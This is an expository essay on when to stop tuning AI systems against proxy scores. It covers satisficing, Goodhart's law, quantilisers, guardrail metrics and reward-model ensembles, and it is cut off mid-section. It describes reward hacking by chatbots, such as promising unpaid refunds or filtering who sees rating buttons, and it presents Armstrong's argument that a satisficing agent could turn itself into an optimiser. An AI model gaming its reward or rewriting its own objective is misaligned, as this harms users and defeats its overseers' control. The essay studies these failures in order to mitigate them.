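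Artinger and colleagues cite two studies in which simple rules predicted better than random forests and regularised regression, which are designed to resist this kind of error. The advantage was greatest in small samples. Neither study was about tuning AI systems. The closest evidence from tuning is that two simple heuristics beat Xie and colleagues' cost-aware rule on some datasets. Neither heuristic used an aspiration level, so the result supports simple stopping rules in general more than it supports Simon's.

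### Fewer trials to prove that something is good enough

It usually takes much less data to show that a configuration beats a fixed level than to show that it beats a close rival. Suppose two configurations of the support chatbot have true thumbs-up rates of 0.70 and 0.72. An engineer wants a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference, and detects this difference 80% of the time. The number of rated conversations needed for each configuration is

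n = 7.85 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 0.02² ≈ 8,100

where 7.85 follows from the 5% and the 80%. To show by the same standard that the first configuration is better than a fixed level of 0.65, the engineer needs

n = 7.85 × (0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 660

The comparison takes 16,200 conversations over the two configurations, about 25 times as many. Most of the difference comes from the larger margin, which is 2.5 times as wide. The number of conversations needed falls with the square of the margin, so this alone divides it by 6.25. The rest comes from measuring one uncertain rate instead of two.

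A satisficer loses this advantage by setting the level too close to what the configurations can achieve. Showing that a configuration at 0.70 beats a level of 0.69 would take about 16,500 conversations, slightly more than the whole comparison. Testing many candidates also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If twenty configurations all fall just short of the level and the engineer gives each one the test above, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

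### Satisficing while serving users

An operator can also learn from live use by sending each conversation to one configuration and favouring the configurations that do well. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a slot machine with several levers. The operator chooses T times among options with unknown average payoffs, and each time sees only the payoff of the option chosen.

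The usual measure of success is *regret*, the total payoff lost by not using the best option every time. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, define *satisficing regret* relative to an acceptable payoff M. Each use of an option with average payoff m adds max(M − m, 0), so an option at or above the acceptable level adds nothing, even if a better one exists. With three configurations and an acceptable level of 0.65, the two measures compare as follows.

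| True thumbs-up rate | Ordinary regret per use | Satisficing regret per use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Ordinary regret has to keep growing. An operator who favours the 0.72 configuration can never be certain that it is better than the 0.70 one, and a mistake loses more thumbs-up the longer the chatbot stays in use. The chance of a mistake should therefore shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T. That chance falls exponentially with the number of times the operator tries the weaker configuration, so the number of tries has to grow with log T. Reverdy and colleagues cite a proof by Lai and Robbins that no policy can do better in the long run. For rates of 0.70 and 0.72, their formula implies that every tenfold increase in T requires about 2,350 more conversations with the weaker configuration, which means 47 fewer thumbs-up than the better one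 would have earned.

A simple policy shows why satisficing regret can stop growing. Suppose two configurations have rates of 0.70 and 0.60, and a rate of 0.65 is good enough. The operator tries each once, then uses any configuration whose average so far is at least 0.65. If neither average is that high, the operator tries both again.

The operator uses the 0.60 configuration only when its average is misleadingly high or the other configuration's is misleadingly low. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given average is on the wrong side of the level after n conversations is at most e^(−0.005n). Summed over all n, these chances come to about 200. Since either average can mislead, the operator uses the weaker configuration at most about 400 times on average, however many conversations the chatbot handles. Each use falls 0.05 short, so the satisficing regret never exceeds about 20 thumbs-up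 on average.

This is weaker than it sounds, because satisficing regret counts only shortfalls below the level. An operator who settles on the 0.70 configuration when a 0.72 one is available has no satisficing regret, but gives up 20,000 thumbs-up in a million conversations. The 16,200-conversation comparison would have lost about 160 thumbs-up. But a chatbot that will handle only 10,000 conversations would not have enough traffic to finish the comparison, and 0.70 may be a sensible place to stop.

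Reverdy and colleagues define further objectives, some of which require only a chosen degree of confidence that an option is satisfactory. Depending on the objective, the operator explores either forever or only a finite number of times. Other objectives require more reliability, applying the threshold for a satisfactory payoff to each payoff instead of the average. If conversation quality scores follow a normal distribution and 7 is acceptable, a configuration that averages 7.5 with a standard deviation of 3 gives an acceptable conversation 57% of the time. One that averages only 7.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, does so 66% of the time, so a satisficer who applies the threshold to each conversation would prefer it.

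The definitions assume that at least one option reaches the level. If the operator demands 0.75 and the best configuration achieves 0.72, every conversation falls at least 0.03 short, and satisficing regret grows in proportion to T. The simple policy above would do especially badly, because no configuration's average would stay above the level and the operator would end up rotating through all of them, including the worst. The operator can lower the level, which is Simon's third step, or switch to an ordinary bandit method after a set number of failures and look for the best option available.

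### A level on which score?

In the support chatbot's search, a threshold of 75% thumbs-up ratings would have ended the search when the share of solved problems was at its peak, while a threshold of 80% would have let it run until that share had fallen by five points. Simon's argument gives no reason to prefer the lower threshold, because he was concerned with how hard good options are to find and assumed that the chooser can recognise one. An operator who sees only thumbs-up ratings has to decide at what point a higher rating no longer means that more problems are being solved.

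## The case for stopping early because the score is only a proxy

The support chatbot's operator could see the thumbs-up rate rising but couldn't see that the chatbot was solving a smaller share of problems. People who favour stopping early consider this normal in tuning. They argue that if nobody can check the intended goal during the search, the operator should stop while the score probably still tracks it. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of error in the score, because some kinds give no reason to stop.

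### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart argued in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a pattern found in past data tends to break down when policymakers try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, all of which can occur in tuning.

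- *Regressional*: choosing a high score also means choosing good luck. The prompt with the best thumbs-up rate out of fifty is probably a good one, but it probably also got easier customers than the others.
- *Extremal*: the search reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Customers may prefer 100-word replies to 300-word ones, but a search that follows this trend down to 5-word replies has left the range that anyone had observed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this kind of failure is hard to anticipate because the change can be sharp.
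- *Causal*: the operator changes something that accompanies quality without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length alone does not make answers more informative.
- *Adversarial*: other people, or other AI systems, respond to the measure for their own ends. If a feed gives a reply 54 times the weight of a like, people who want a large audience have a reason to post things that start arguments.

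*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to this list on the grounds that the regressional kind is only the unavoidable error of selecting on an imperfect measure, whereas "Goodhart" suggests that something has gone unexpectedly wrong. The two do call for different responses from someone deciding when to stop.

### When the error is only noise

Suppose each configuration's score is its true value plus an error. The true value and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The operator tries some configurations at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

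| Configurations tried | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Half of the winner's score comes from error, because errors vary as much as true values do. If the errors had half the standard deviation, and so a quarter of the variance, they would account for only a fifth of the score.

An operator who believes the winning score will be disappointed, and the disappointment grows with the length of the search. More searching still raises the true value on average in this case, although going from 100 trials to 1,000 adds only about 0.5. The remedy for regressional error, according to *Embedded Agency*, is to "just use Bayes", which here means halving every score. This doesn't change which configuration wins, but it halves the expected gain from another trial, so an operator who weighs that gain against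 the resources it uses will stop sooner.

The score also becomes less informative as the search goes on. In this example, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all configurations, but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the correlation among the top scores falls to zero as the top fraction shrinks, though very slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern "benign" because the true value still rises without limit. They show that the pattern also holds when the errors depend on the true values, as long as the two are jointly normal and the true values vary more than the errors.

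The chatbot improved for five trials and then got worse, which errors of this type cannot explain. With normal distributions, the average true value changes linearly with the score, so it either keeps improving as the score rises or, if the errors are large and strongly negatively correlated with the true values, gets worse from the first trial.

### Rare but enormous errors

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Extreme values are then far more common than under a normal distribution. In tuning, a fault that occasionally counts one customer's rating thousands of times could produce heavy-tailed errors in the score.

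El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a case in which true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow a heavy-tailed power law. For example, suppose every error is at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability (0.1/x)³. The table shows what happens when an operator picks configurations at random from those above a required score.

| Required score | Configurations that reach it | Their average true value |
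|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 0.72 |
| 1.1 | 5% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 560 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,700 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 in 89,000 | 0.56 |

Raising the required score leads to better configurations up to a score of about 1.1. Beyond that, the configurations get worse, and their average value eventually falls back towards 0.50, which the operator could have had without any search.

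A configuration with a true value of 1 scores at least 1.1 if its error is at least 0.1, which it always is. A configuration with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 1.1, which happens about once in 1,300 cases, so a threshold of 1.1 separates the two very well. To score at least 5, the good configuration needs an error of at least 4 and the bad one an error of at least 5. The good one is only about twice as likely to reach that score, so a score of 5 is weak evidence of a high true value and mostly shows that the error was very large.

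An operator could easily miss this danger, because the overall correlation between score and true value in this example is 0.96. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation is ρ, selecting a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 49%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is cautious in this example, because it would stop at the top 30%, while the average true value peaks at around the top 8%.

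Heavy-tailed error in the score does no harm if the true values have even heavier tails. A very high score then usually means a very good configuration, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between score and true value among top scorers approaches 1.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version. If the error in the score is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the required score eventually brings the average true value of the selected options back to that of an unselected option. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, that average grows without limit, provided the true values have no upper limit.

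As a safeguard when training chatbots, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward if the model's behaviour moves away from that of the original model. When the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can behave as before nearly always and very rarely give an answer with an extremely high reward. One answer in a thousand with a reward of a million raises the average reward by about a thousand. Kwa and colleagues' main result is a proof that such a model can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small penalty, while being no more useful than the original.

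They then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with two open reward models, and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot with one of the two. The rewards for the chatbot's texts looked approximately normal. For random text, one model's rewards also looked approximately normal, while the other's were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards and found none extreme enough to defeat the penalty, although no search could cover all possible texts.

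Optimising these reward models would be safe if their errors were both light-tailed and independent of the true values. But other experiments have found that quality falls when a search optimises a reward model's score too far. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

### Options that raise the score by doing damage

When a chatbot promises refunds the company will not pay, users give it a thumbs-up for the promise, which raises its score but makes it a worse chatbot. In such cases the score is most inflated for bad configurations, and a strong search will favour them.

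El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that selecting for a higher proxy score can do unlimited damage. In their example, the score's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, so checking the mean and variance would not reveal a problem. But worse configurations have heavier-tailed errors, so as the required score rises, the configurations that reach it become worse without limit.

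Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case in which large errors tend to accompany low true values. They find that the average true value of the top scorers falls to its minimum as the required score rises, and falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. Doubling the required score cuts the average true value to about a quarter for one distribution in the family they study, and to a sixteenth for another with a lighter tail. Lighter tails are safer when errors are independent of true value, so an operator who measures only the tail could draw the wrong conclusion.

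El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system with one tunable setting, which controlled how much the system adjusted its recommendations after each user response. The simulated users gradually came to want whatever they had been shown. The score underestimated this effect because it was calculated as if a user's original taste counted as much as 50 past recommendations, when it actually counted as much as five.

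In a simple model with 100,000 random settings, the score and the true value had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting had a true value of 56,539, but the one with the highest score had a true value of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that a model this simple is not compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that the highest-scoring setting can be far worse than the best one, even when the score is a good guide to most settings.

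### Stopping while every plausible goal still improves

If the score may diverge from the goal, the operator needs a way to tell when it does. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from how far apart the proxy and the goal could be.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" represents an agent's behaviour as a point in a space, whose coordinates give how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The agent's total reward is a weighted sum of those coordinates, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space. Two reward functions that rank all behaviours identically have an angle of 0° between them, and the angle grows as their rankings diverge.

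In a simplified example, a chatbot's replies can contain solutions, which take 100 words each, and compliments, which take 50, with fractions allowed and a limit of 150 words per reply. Customers rate a reply by giving one point for each solution or compliment. The company also values a solution at one point, but loses 0.2 points for each compliment. On a graph with solutions on one axis and compliments on the other, the direction that raises the rating fastest is 56° from the direction that raises the company's value fastest.

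| Point in the search | Solutions | Compliments | Rating | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replies reach 150 words | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| End | 0 | 3 | 3 | −0.6 |

At first, the search raises the rating fastest by adding solutions and compliments together, which improves every goal less than 90° from the proxy. Once replies reach 150 words, the search can raise the rating further only by replacing each solution with two compliments, a path 72° from the proxy's direction. A goal on the opposite side of the proxy from this path could be more than 90° from the path and get worse. Only goals within 18° of the proxy are sure to keep improving.

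The operator can detect the turn without knowing the true goal, because the rating now rises more slowly for the same amount of change. If the goal is at most θ away from the proxy, the rule is to stop when

gain in proxy per unit of distance < sin θ × the gain when moving straight along the proxy's direction

In the example, the gain per unit of distance drops to 0.32 of its original rate when replies reach 150 words. This is below the limit of 0.83, the sine of 56°, so the search should stop there. An operator who was sure the angle was at most 15° would have a limit of 0.26 and could safely continue.

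Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping at this point gives the best worst-case result of any point on the search's path, provided that the gain per unit of distance always declines. They tested this stopping rule in small artificial worlds, such as grids in which an agent walks to a target, using proxies at various angles from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule, but never fell when the rule was used.

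In exchange for this protection, the rule gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that stopping may lose true reward as well as proxy reward. The rule ends the search as soon as any goal within the angle would suffer, even though most of the others would still be improving. In about four out of five experiments, there was no fall to prevent. The researchers recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

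The rule also requires the operator to estimate the angle. Too high an estimate stops the search too soon, but too low an estimate can lead to a result as bad as having no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with a more expensive measure of the goal, such as expert judgement. The chatbot company could use its follow-up telephone calls for this. Calculating how often a large language model takes each action in each situation is harder, because it would take many trial runs and still give only a noisy estimate.

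### Why a threshold is a weak defence

A satisficer who accepts a 75% thumbs-up rate instead of seeking the highest possible can still run into these problems, because any configuration above 75% counts as acceptable, no matter how it achieved that rate.

Suppose that 10% of configurations legitimately score at least 75%, and another 1% score 95% by showing the rating buttons only to customers who have just said thank you. An operator who tries configurations at random and takes the first one to reach 75% has a 9% chance of choosing one that filters its ratings this way. If the operator raises the threshold to 85%, which only 0.5% of configurations can reach legitimately, the chance rises to 67%.

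A modest target score helps because more configurations reach it honestly than by cheating. That advantage disappears if the tuner does not search at random, because a program that learns from earlier trials and looks for the highest scores may well reach the cheating configurations first.

In the mathematics of Goodhart's law, a demanding satisficer differs little from an optimiser. Manheim and Garrabrant represent optimisation as accepting only options above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues do the same in one theorem, and note that this model could describe a satisficer who picks acceptable options at random.

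Another problem arises when the satisficer is an AI agent that chooses its own methods. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) argues that such an agent could reach its target by turning itself into an optimiser or building one. An optimiser's expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's, and for an agent that can modify itself, becoming an optimiser may be easier than working out a complicated plan. For instance, an agent told to get a chatbot's score to 75% might start an exhaustive automated search and release whatever it found.

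In an example from a reader's comment on Armstrong's essay, Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. A coin toss on a game show decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes through to a second round, where she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss her expected prize is 8.5, below her target. If she makes herself an optimiser before the toss, she will hold out for the 10, which raises her expected prize to 9.

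Other readers objected that this depends on how one defines a satisficer, since Sally has no reason to change if a tenth paperclip gives her no extra satisfaction. Armstrong replied that she would then already be an optimiser of a quantity with an upper limit. A satisficer that can already reach its target has no need to change either, though its definition doesn't rule out changing.

A later proposal, *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, has the agent aim for an expected result equal to the target, not above it. This removes the reason to overshoot, but an agent can still cheat to meet a target of exactly 75%.

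### Quantilisers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantiliser*, a selection method that limits how strongly it favours high scores. It starts with a distribution of options that people trust, such as the configurations that experienced engineers would propose. It then ranks the options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* describes this as a way of making satisficing precise.

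The quantiliser picks any given option with at most 1/q times the probability that the option has in the trusted distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of drawing an option from that distribution at random. If 1 in 10,000 of the engineers' configurations would be disastrous, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks a disastrous one with a probability of at most 1 in 100. The worst case occurs when every disastrous configuration scores in the top 1%. An unlimited search would be certain to pick a disastrous configuration if it had the highest score.

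Simpler methods can offer the same protection. An operator who draws configurations at random from the trusted distribution and takes the first that scores in its top 1% is using a quantiliser with q = 0.01. Taking the best of 100 random draws is no riskier, since the probability that any of the 100 is disastrous is also at most 1 in 100. The quantiliser gets the highest average score for the same limit on risk. If scores are normally distributed, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 100 draws averages 2.51.

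A smaller q raises both the average score and the possible harm, so the operator can look for the value that best balances them. Suppose scores are normally distributed and accurate except for disasters, and a disaster is as bad as losing 100 standard deviations of score. If the trusted distribution produces a disaster 1 time in 10,000, its expected loss from disasters is 0.01 standard deviations.

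| q | Average score | Highest possible expected loss | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 0.5 | 1.92 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

The best choice in this table is to pick from the top 2%. Selecting more strictly can gain little and risks a great deal.

This reasoning applies when a configuration may be much worse than its score suggests but not much better. If the hidden harm can only be small, the operator may as well take the highest score. If hidden effects can be enormously good as well as enormously bad, the guarantee fails, because a quantiliser might reject the options with hidden benefits. The operator can then match the safety of the trusted distribution only by drawing from it without selecting.

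Four conditions therefore have to hold before a quantiliser is worth using:

- A modest improvement on what the engineers would have done is enough.
- The engineers have dealt with every serious harm, either by including it in the score or by rarely proposing configurations that cause it.
- Selecting by score does not make large hidden benefits rarer.
- Scores differ enough to justify departing from the engineers' usual choices.

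The second condition is the hardest to check in tuning. An operator might trust configurations similar to ones already proven in public, but has much less reason to trust those an automated search produces. A 1-in-10,000 rate of disasters is also difficult to confirm, because a thousand trials would probably contain none.

Some critics say that quantilisers are nothing new, because they only limit how much information an optimiser can use. Picking from the top 1/1,024 of options takes about 10 bits of selection, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In a long list of options drawn at random, about one in 1,024 will be in that top group, so an optimiser could identify one by its position on the list using roughly 10 bits. If the options are programs or plans that a computer can write out, a quantiliser and an optimiser whose entire output is limited to about that length perform about equally well. People at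 MIRI had already considered restricting an AI's outputs and found it unsatisfactory as a safeguard, so the critics see no reason to expect more from quantilisers.

This objection is serious for a very capable AI that can choose any plan, because a short instruction can start something very dangerous. It matters less for an operator choosing among configurations that engineers have proposed. That operator wants to limit selection, and the guarantee on harm still holds. But the objection shows that the protection comes from the trusted distribution and the limit on selection. Picking at random adds little, as the comparison with the best of 100 draws also suggests.

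MIRI notes that quantilisers behave poorly when they make repeated choices. An operator who retunes a chatbot every week for a year with q = 0.01 could have a 41% chance of releasing a disastrous configuration at least once. Picking one of the engineers' proposals at random each week would carry a risk of about 0.5% over the same year. Retuning that often is safe only if someone can catch a bad configuration before its release.

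## The case for guarding the score and optimising on

Stopping early avoids the risk but also gives up improvements, as Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule did. People who favour guarding the score think an operator can often do better by correcting the score. If a support chatbot gets thumbs-up ratings by promising refunds, the company can start counting those promises and keep looking for a better chatbot.

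In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for engineers, Ng (2018) describes a team whose cat detector did well on pictures from websites but badly on users' phone photos, which were darker and blurrier. Stopping the tuning sooner would not have helped, because testing on clear pictures doesn't measure how well a detector handles blurry ones. Ng recommends putting phone photos into the validation and test sets, after which the team can tune as hard as before.

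### One measure to optimise, limits on the rest

Many scores mislead because they leave something out. A team that tunes only for accuracy may end up with a classifier that is too slow to use. Ng gives the example of a choice between these three:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80 ms |
| B | 92% | 95 ms |
| C | 95% | 1,500 ms |

The team could combine the columns in a formula, such as accuracy minus half the running time, but Ng finds this unnatural. The winner can also depend on the units. With accuracy in percentage points and time in milliseconds, A wins with 50 against B's 44.5. With time in seconds, C wins with 94.25. If accuracy is also written as a fraction, B wins with 0.87.

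Ng suggests setting an acceptable running time, say 100 milliseconds, and then choosing the most accurate classifier within that limit, which is B. Running time is then a *satisficing metric*, which only has to be good enough, and accuracy is the *optimising metric*. With N measures, a team can set limits on N − 1 of them and optimise the last. For a device that listens for a spoken "Alexa", a team might allow one false alarm every 24 hours and minimise the number of times the device misses the word.

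Simon's job-seeker set a minimum for every criterion and took the first job that met them all. Ng's rule sets no upper limit on one measure, which suits products where small gains remain valuable. Ng has seen teams in advertising and web search work hard for an improvement of 0.01%, because it directly affected profits.

A guardrail metric is a satisficing metric that exists to prevent harm. The support chatbot's operator could keep thumbs-up as the optimising metric and require that at least 64% of customers have their problem solved a week later. That would rule out the configuration from trial 20, which had an 80% thumbs-up rate but only 61% of problems solved. The operator could still continue the search past trial 10 to look for configurations that raise ratings in some other way, which a rule that stops the search would not allow.

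Measuring the share of solved problems to within three percentage points takes about 1,000 telephone calls per configuration. At $5 a call, that costs $5,000, compared with $2,000 for the trial itself. The company could save money by calling customers only when a configuration beats the incumbent on ratings. *ACE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) addresses a similar problem in hyperparameter search, where checking a model against a limit takes extra computing. Its method estimates how often each trial is worth checking, and ends poor trials early based on both the score and the limit. It was tested on models that had to meet a fairness requirement.

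### Searching within limits at Facebook

Bayesian optimisation can take limits into account when it chooses the next trial. The usual method is to multiply a configuration's expected improvement by the probability that it meets every limit:

constrained expected improvement = expected improvement × probability of meeting the limits

In the earlier example with an incumbent at 80% accuracy, one configuration had an expected improvement of 0.54 points and a riskier one had 0.76. Suppose the first has a 95% chance of replying within three seconds and the riskier one only 60%. Multiplying each expected improvement by that chance gives 0.51 and 0.46, so the tuner now tries the safer configuration first.

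*Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (Letham, Karrer and colleagues, 2017) adapted this method to A/B tests at Facebook, where measurement error can be as large as the differences between configurations. Error that large makes it uncertain which configurations have met the limits and which of those is best. The adapted method draws many sets of plausible true values for the configurations already tried, calculates the constrained expected improvement under each set, and averages the results.

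In simulations on four test problems, the method matched or beat three others. One of those accepted a configuration as the best so far only if it was at least 99% likely to meet each limit. When measurements were noisy, often no configuration qualified, and the tuner then searched only for ones that would, without regard to the objective. A guardrail that requires too much certainty can therefore stop optimisation.

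Facebook's engineers used the new method to tune six settings of a system that selects content for ranking. They maximised one measure while keeping another above a minimum, and configurations that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. After 31 initial configurations, the method proposed three more. One of these stayed above the minimum and beat both the existing system and all 31 initial configurations.

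The proposed configurations lay close to the floor, as expected when two measures conflict, because the search lowers the guarded score as far as the floor allows in order to improve the other measure. An operator should therefore set the floor at a level that would be acceptable permanently. Because measurements are noisy, a configuration that measures exactly at the floor has roughly an even chance of being below it.

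In another experiment, the engineers tuned seven settings of the software that compiles Facebook's code, aiming to cut processor time without raising peak memory use. They ran 100 tests of several hours each, and the 83rd gave the best result. The 30 initial configurations had a median probability of 77% of meeting the memory limit, compared with 89% for the 70 that the method chose.

More guardrails mean more false alarms. If an operator checks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless configuration has a 64% chance of triggering at least one alarm. Someone then has to judge which alarms matter. Letham and colleagues report that teams running A/B tests often prefer to choose the final configuration by hand, because the choice can have lasting effects and they can weigh the trade-offs better than the tuner can.

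### Thresholds for a chatbot's answers

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the same division to text as a chatbot writes it. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. To show that a threshold can be enough, the researchers sorted answers by a harmlessness score from −36 to 0 and had them judged by the language model GPT-4, which rated more than 90% of the answers scoring −12 or above as harmless.

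SITAlign needs no retraining. It repeats four steps for each token (a word or part of a word) that the chatbot writes:

1. Take ten likely next tokens.
2. For each one, generate continuations and score them with every reward model, to estimate the rewards of the finished answer.
3. Calculate how much weight each secondary reward needs for its expected value to reach its threshold. A reward that would reach it anyway gets no weight.
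4. Raise the probability of tokens with a high weighted total, and draw the next token.

Suppose the chatbot is choosing between two equally likely tokens. One leads to an answer with a helpfulness of 2 and a harmlessness of −16, the other to an answer with 1 and −8. If each token's probability is made proportional to e raised to the power of its helpfulness, the chatbot picks the more helpful one 73% of the time. Expected harmlessness is then −13.8, which is below the threshold of −12. Adding harmlessness with a weight of 1/8 brings both totals to 0, so each token gets a probability of 50% and expected harmlessness is exactly −12. The threshold holds only on average, and the chatbot still starts the answer that scores −16 half the time.

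The researchers compared SITAlign with MOD, which maximises a weighted sum of the rewards, on three pairs of goals: helpfulness and harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and the quality and faithfulness of summaries. They had GPT-4 compare each method's answers with those of a baseline chat model, and counted how often the method won or tied. They set SITAlign's thresholds so that it would win or tie half the time on the secondary goal.

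SITAlign beat MOD on the main goal in all three cases, by 22.3% for helpfulness with a harmlessness threshold and by about 10% for helpfulness with a humour threshold. MOD did better on the secondary goals because it keeps raising them past the threshold. SITAlign's advantage therefore matters only to someone who agrees that the threshold is high enough. GPT-4 also helped to justify the threshold and judged the results, so any blind spot it has would affect both.

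The researchers did not test whether thresholds reduce over-optimisation, and their conclusion leaves this to future work. There is reason to doubt that they do, because SITAlign still maximises a learned helpfulness reward and its guardrails are also learned rewards.

### Using several reward models

If the score is wrong for some answers but not others, the operator can try to detect where it is unreliable and trust it less there. An early method was to train several reward models and look for disagreement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five on the same data, with different random starting points. They compared three ways of combining the scores, which can lead to different choices:

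| | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 5, 5, 6, 5, 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Answer 2 | 4, 3, 4, 3, 16 | 6 | 3 | −6.6 |

Averaging selects answer 2 because of a single very high score, which is probably a mistake. Taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement selects answer 1.

Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model, rather than people, as the true standard of quality. In some experiments they gave the smaller models wrong labels for 25% of the training comparisons, to match roughly how often human raters disagree. They then ran best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers per question. Quality never fell when they used the lowest score or the penalty, but it fell with averaging when the labels were noisy. By the end, the groups of models had improved quality over a single reward model by up to about 30%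 with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Using the lowest score or the penalty reduced it, but eliminated it only when the researchers also added a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, that second penalty had to be 20 times as large and noticeably lowered performance. Most of the benefit of using a group of reward models came from the first four.

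### Distrusting unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes a two-stage method called "caution", which uses one reward model and a small additional network that detects unusual answers. The method assumes that a reward model is most likely to be wrong about answers unlike the ones it learned from, and that best-of-N finds more such answers as N grows.

Before use, the chatbot writes ordinary answers to a set of training questions. The reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers as it works out a score, and the small network learns to predict those numbers. The network's predictions become accurate for typical answers but stay inaccurate for strange ones.

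In use, the program compares the network's prediction with the reward model's actual numbers for each of the N answers, and lowers the reward in proportion to the error:

cautious score = reward − λ × prediction error

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and best-of-N selects by the cautious score instead of the reward. This approach is a form of *pessimism*, which means judging an option by a low estimate of its value when the estimate is uncertain. (Other methods leave the rewards alone and soften the selection.)

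Yu and colleagues tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on two harder sets. They trained the small network only on GSM8K questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512, the largest N they tried.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
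| Reward with penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, ordinary best-of-N improved at first as N grew, then lost almost eight points. Yu and colleagues write that the cautious version kept improving, but in their own figures it was 1.5 points below its peak by N = 512, though still almost ten points ahead of ordinary best-of-N.

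For a problem about the difference between two people's laundry, the reward model gave its highest score out of 1,000 answers to a long, tidy solution that was wrong and did not follow the required format. Caution moved that answer down to 996th place. For a problem about a pet shop, it moved a short, correct answer from 976th place to first.

The results for the penalty alone weaken the case for repairing the reward and continuing to optimise it. On both harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. Adding the reward back made the results worse, and on BigBench-Hard accuracy still fell by 7.5 points as N grew. The penalty also counts against answers that are unusual because they are exceptionally good.

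Neither disagreement nor unfamiliarity reveals a mistake that all the models share. If the raters liked promises of refunds, five reward models trained on their choices would probably all score such promises highly. If the chatbot often makes such promises, they will also look typical. Yu and colleagues cite a paper in which Eisenstein and others say, in the title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

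### What happens to anything left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a result about goals that the score omits. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum. A machine raises a score that depends on only some of these attributes.

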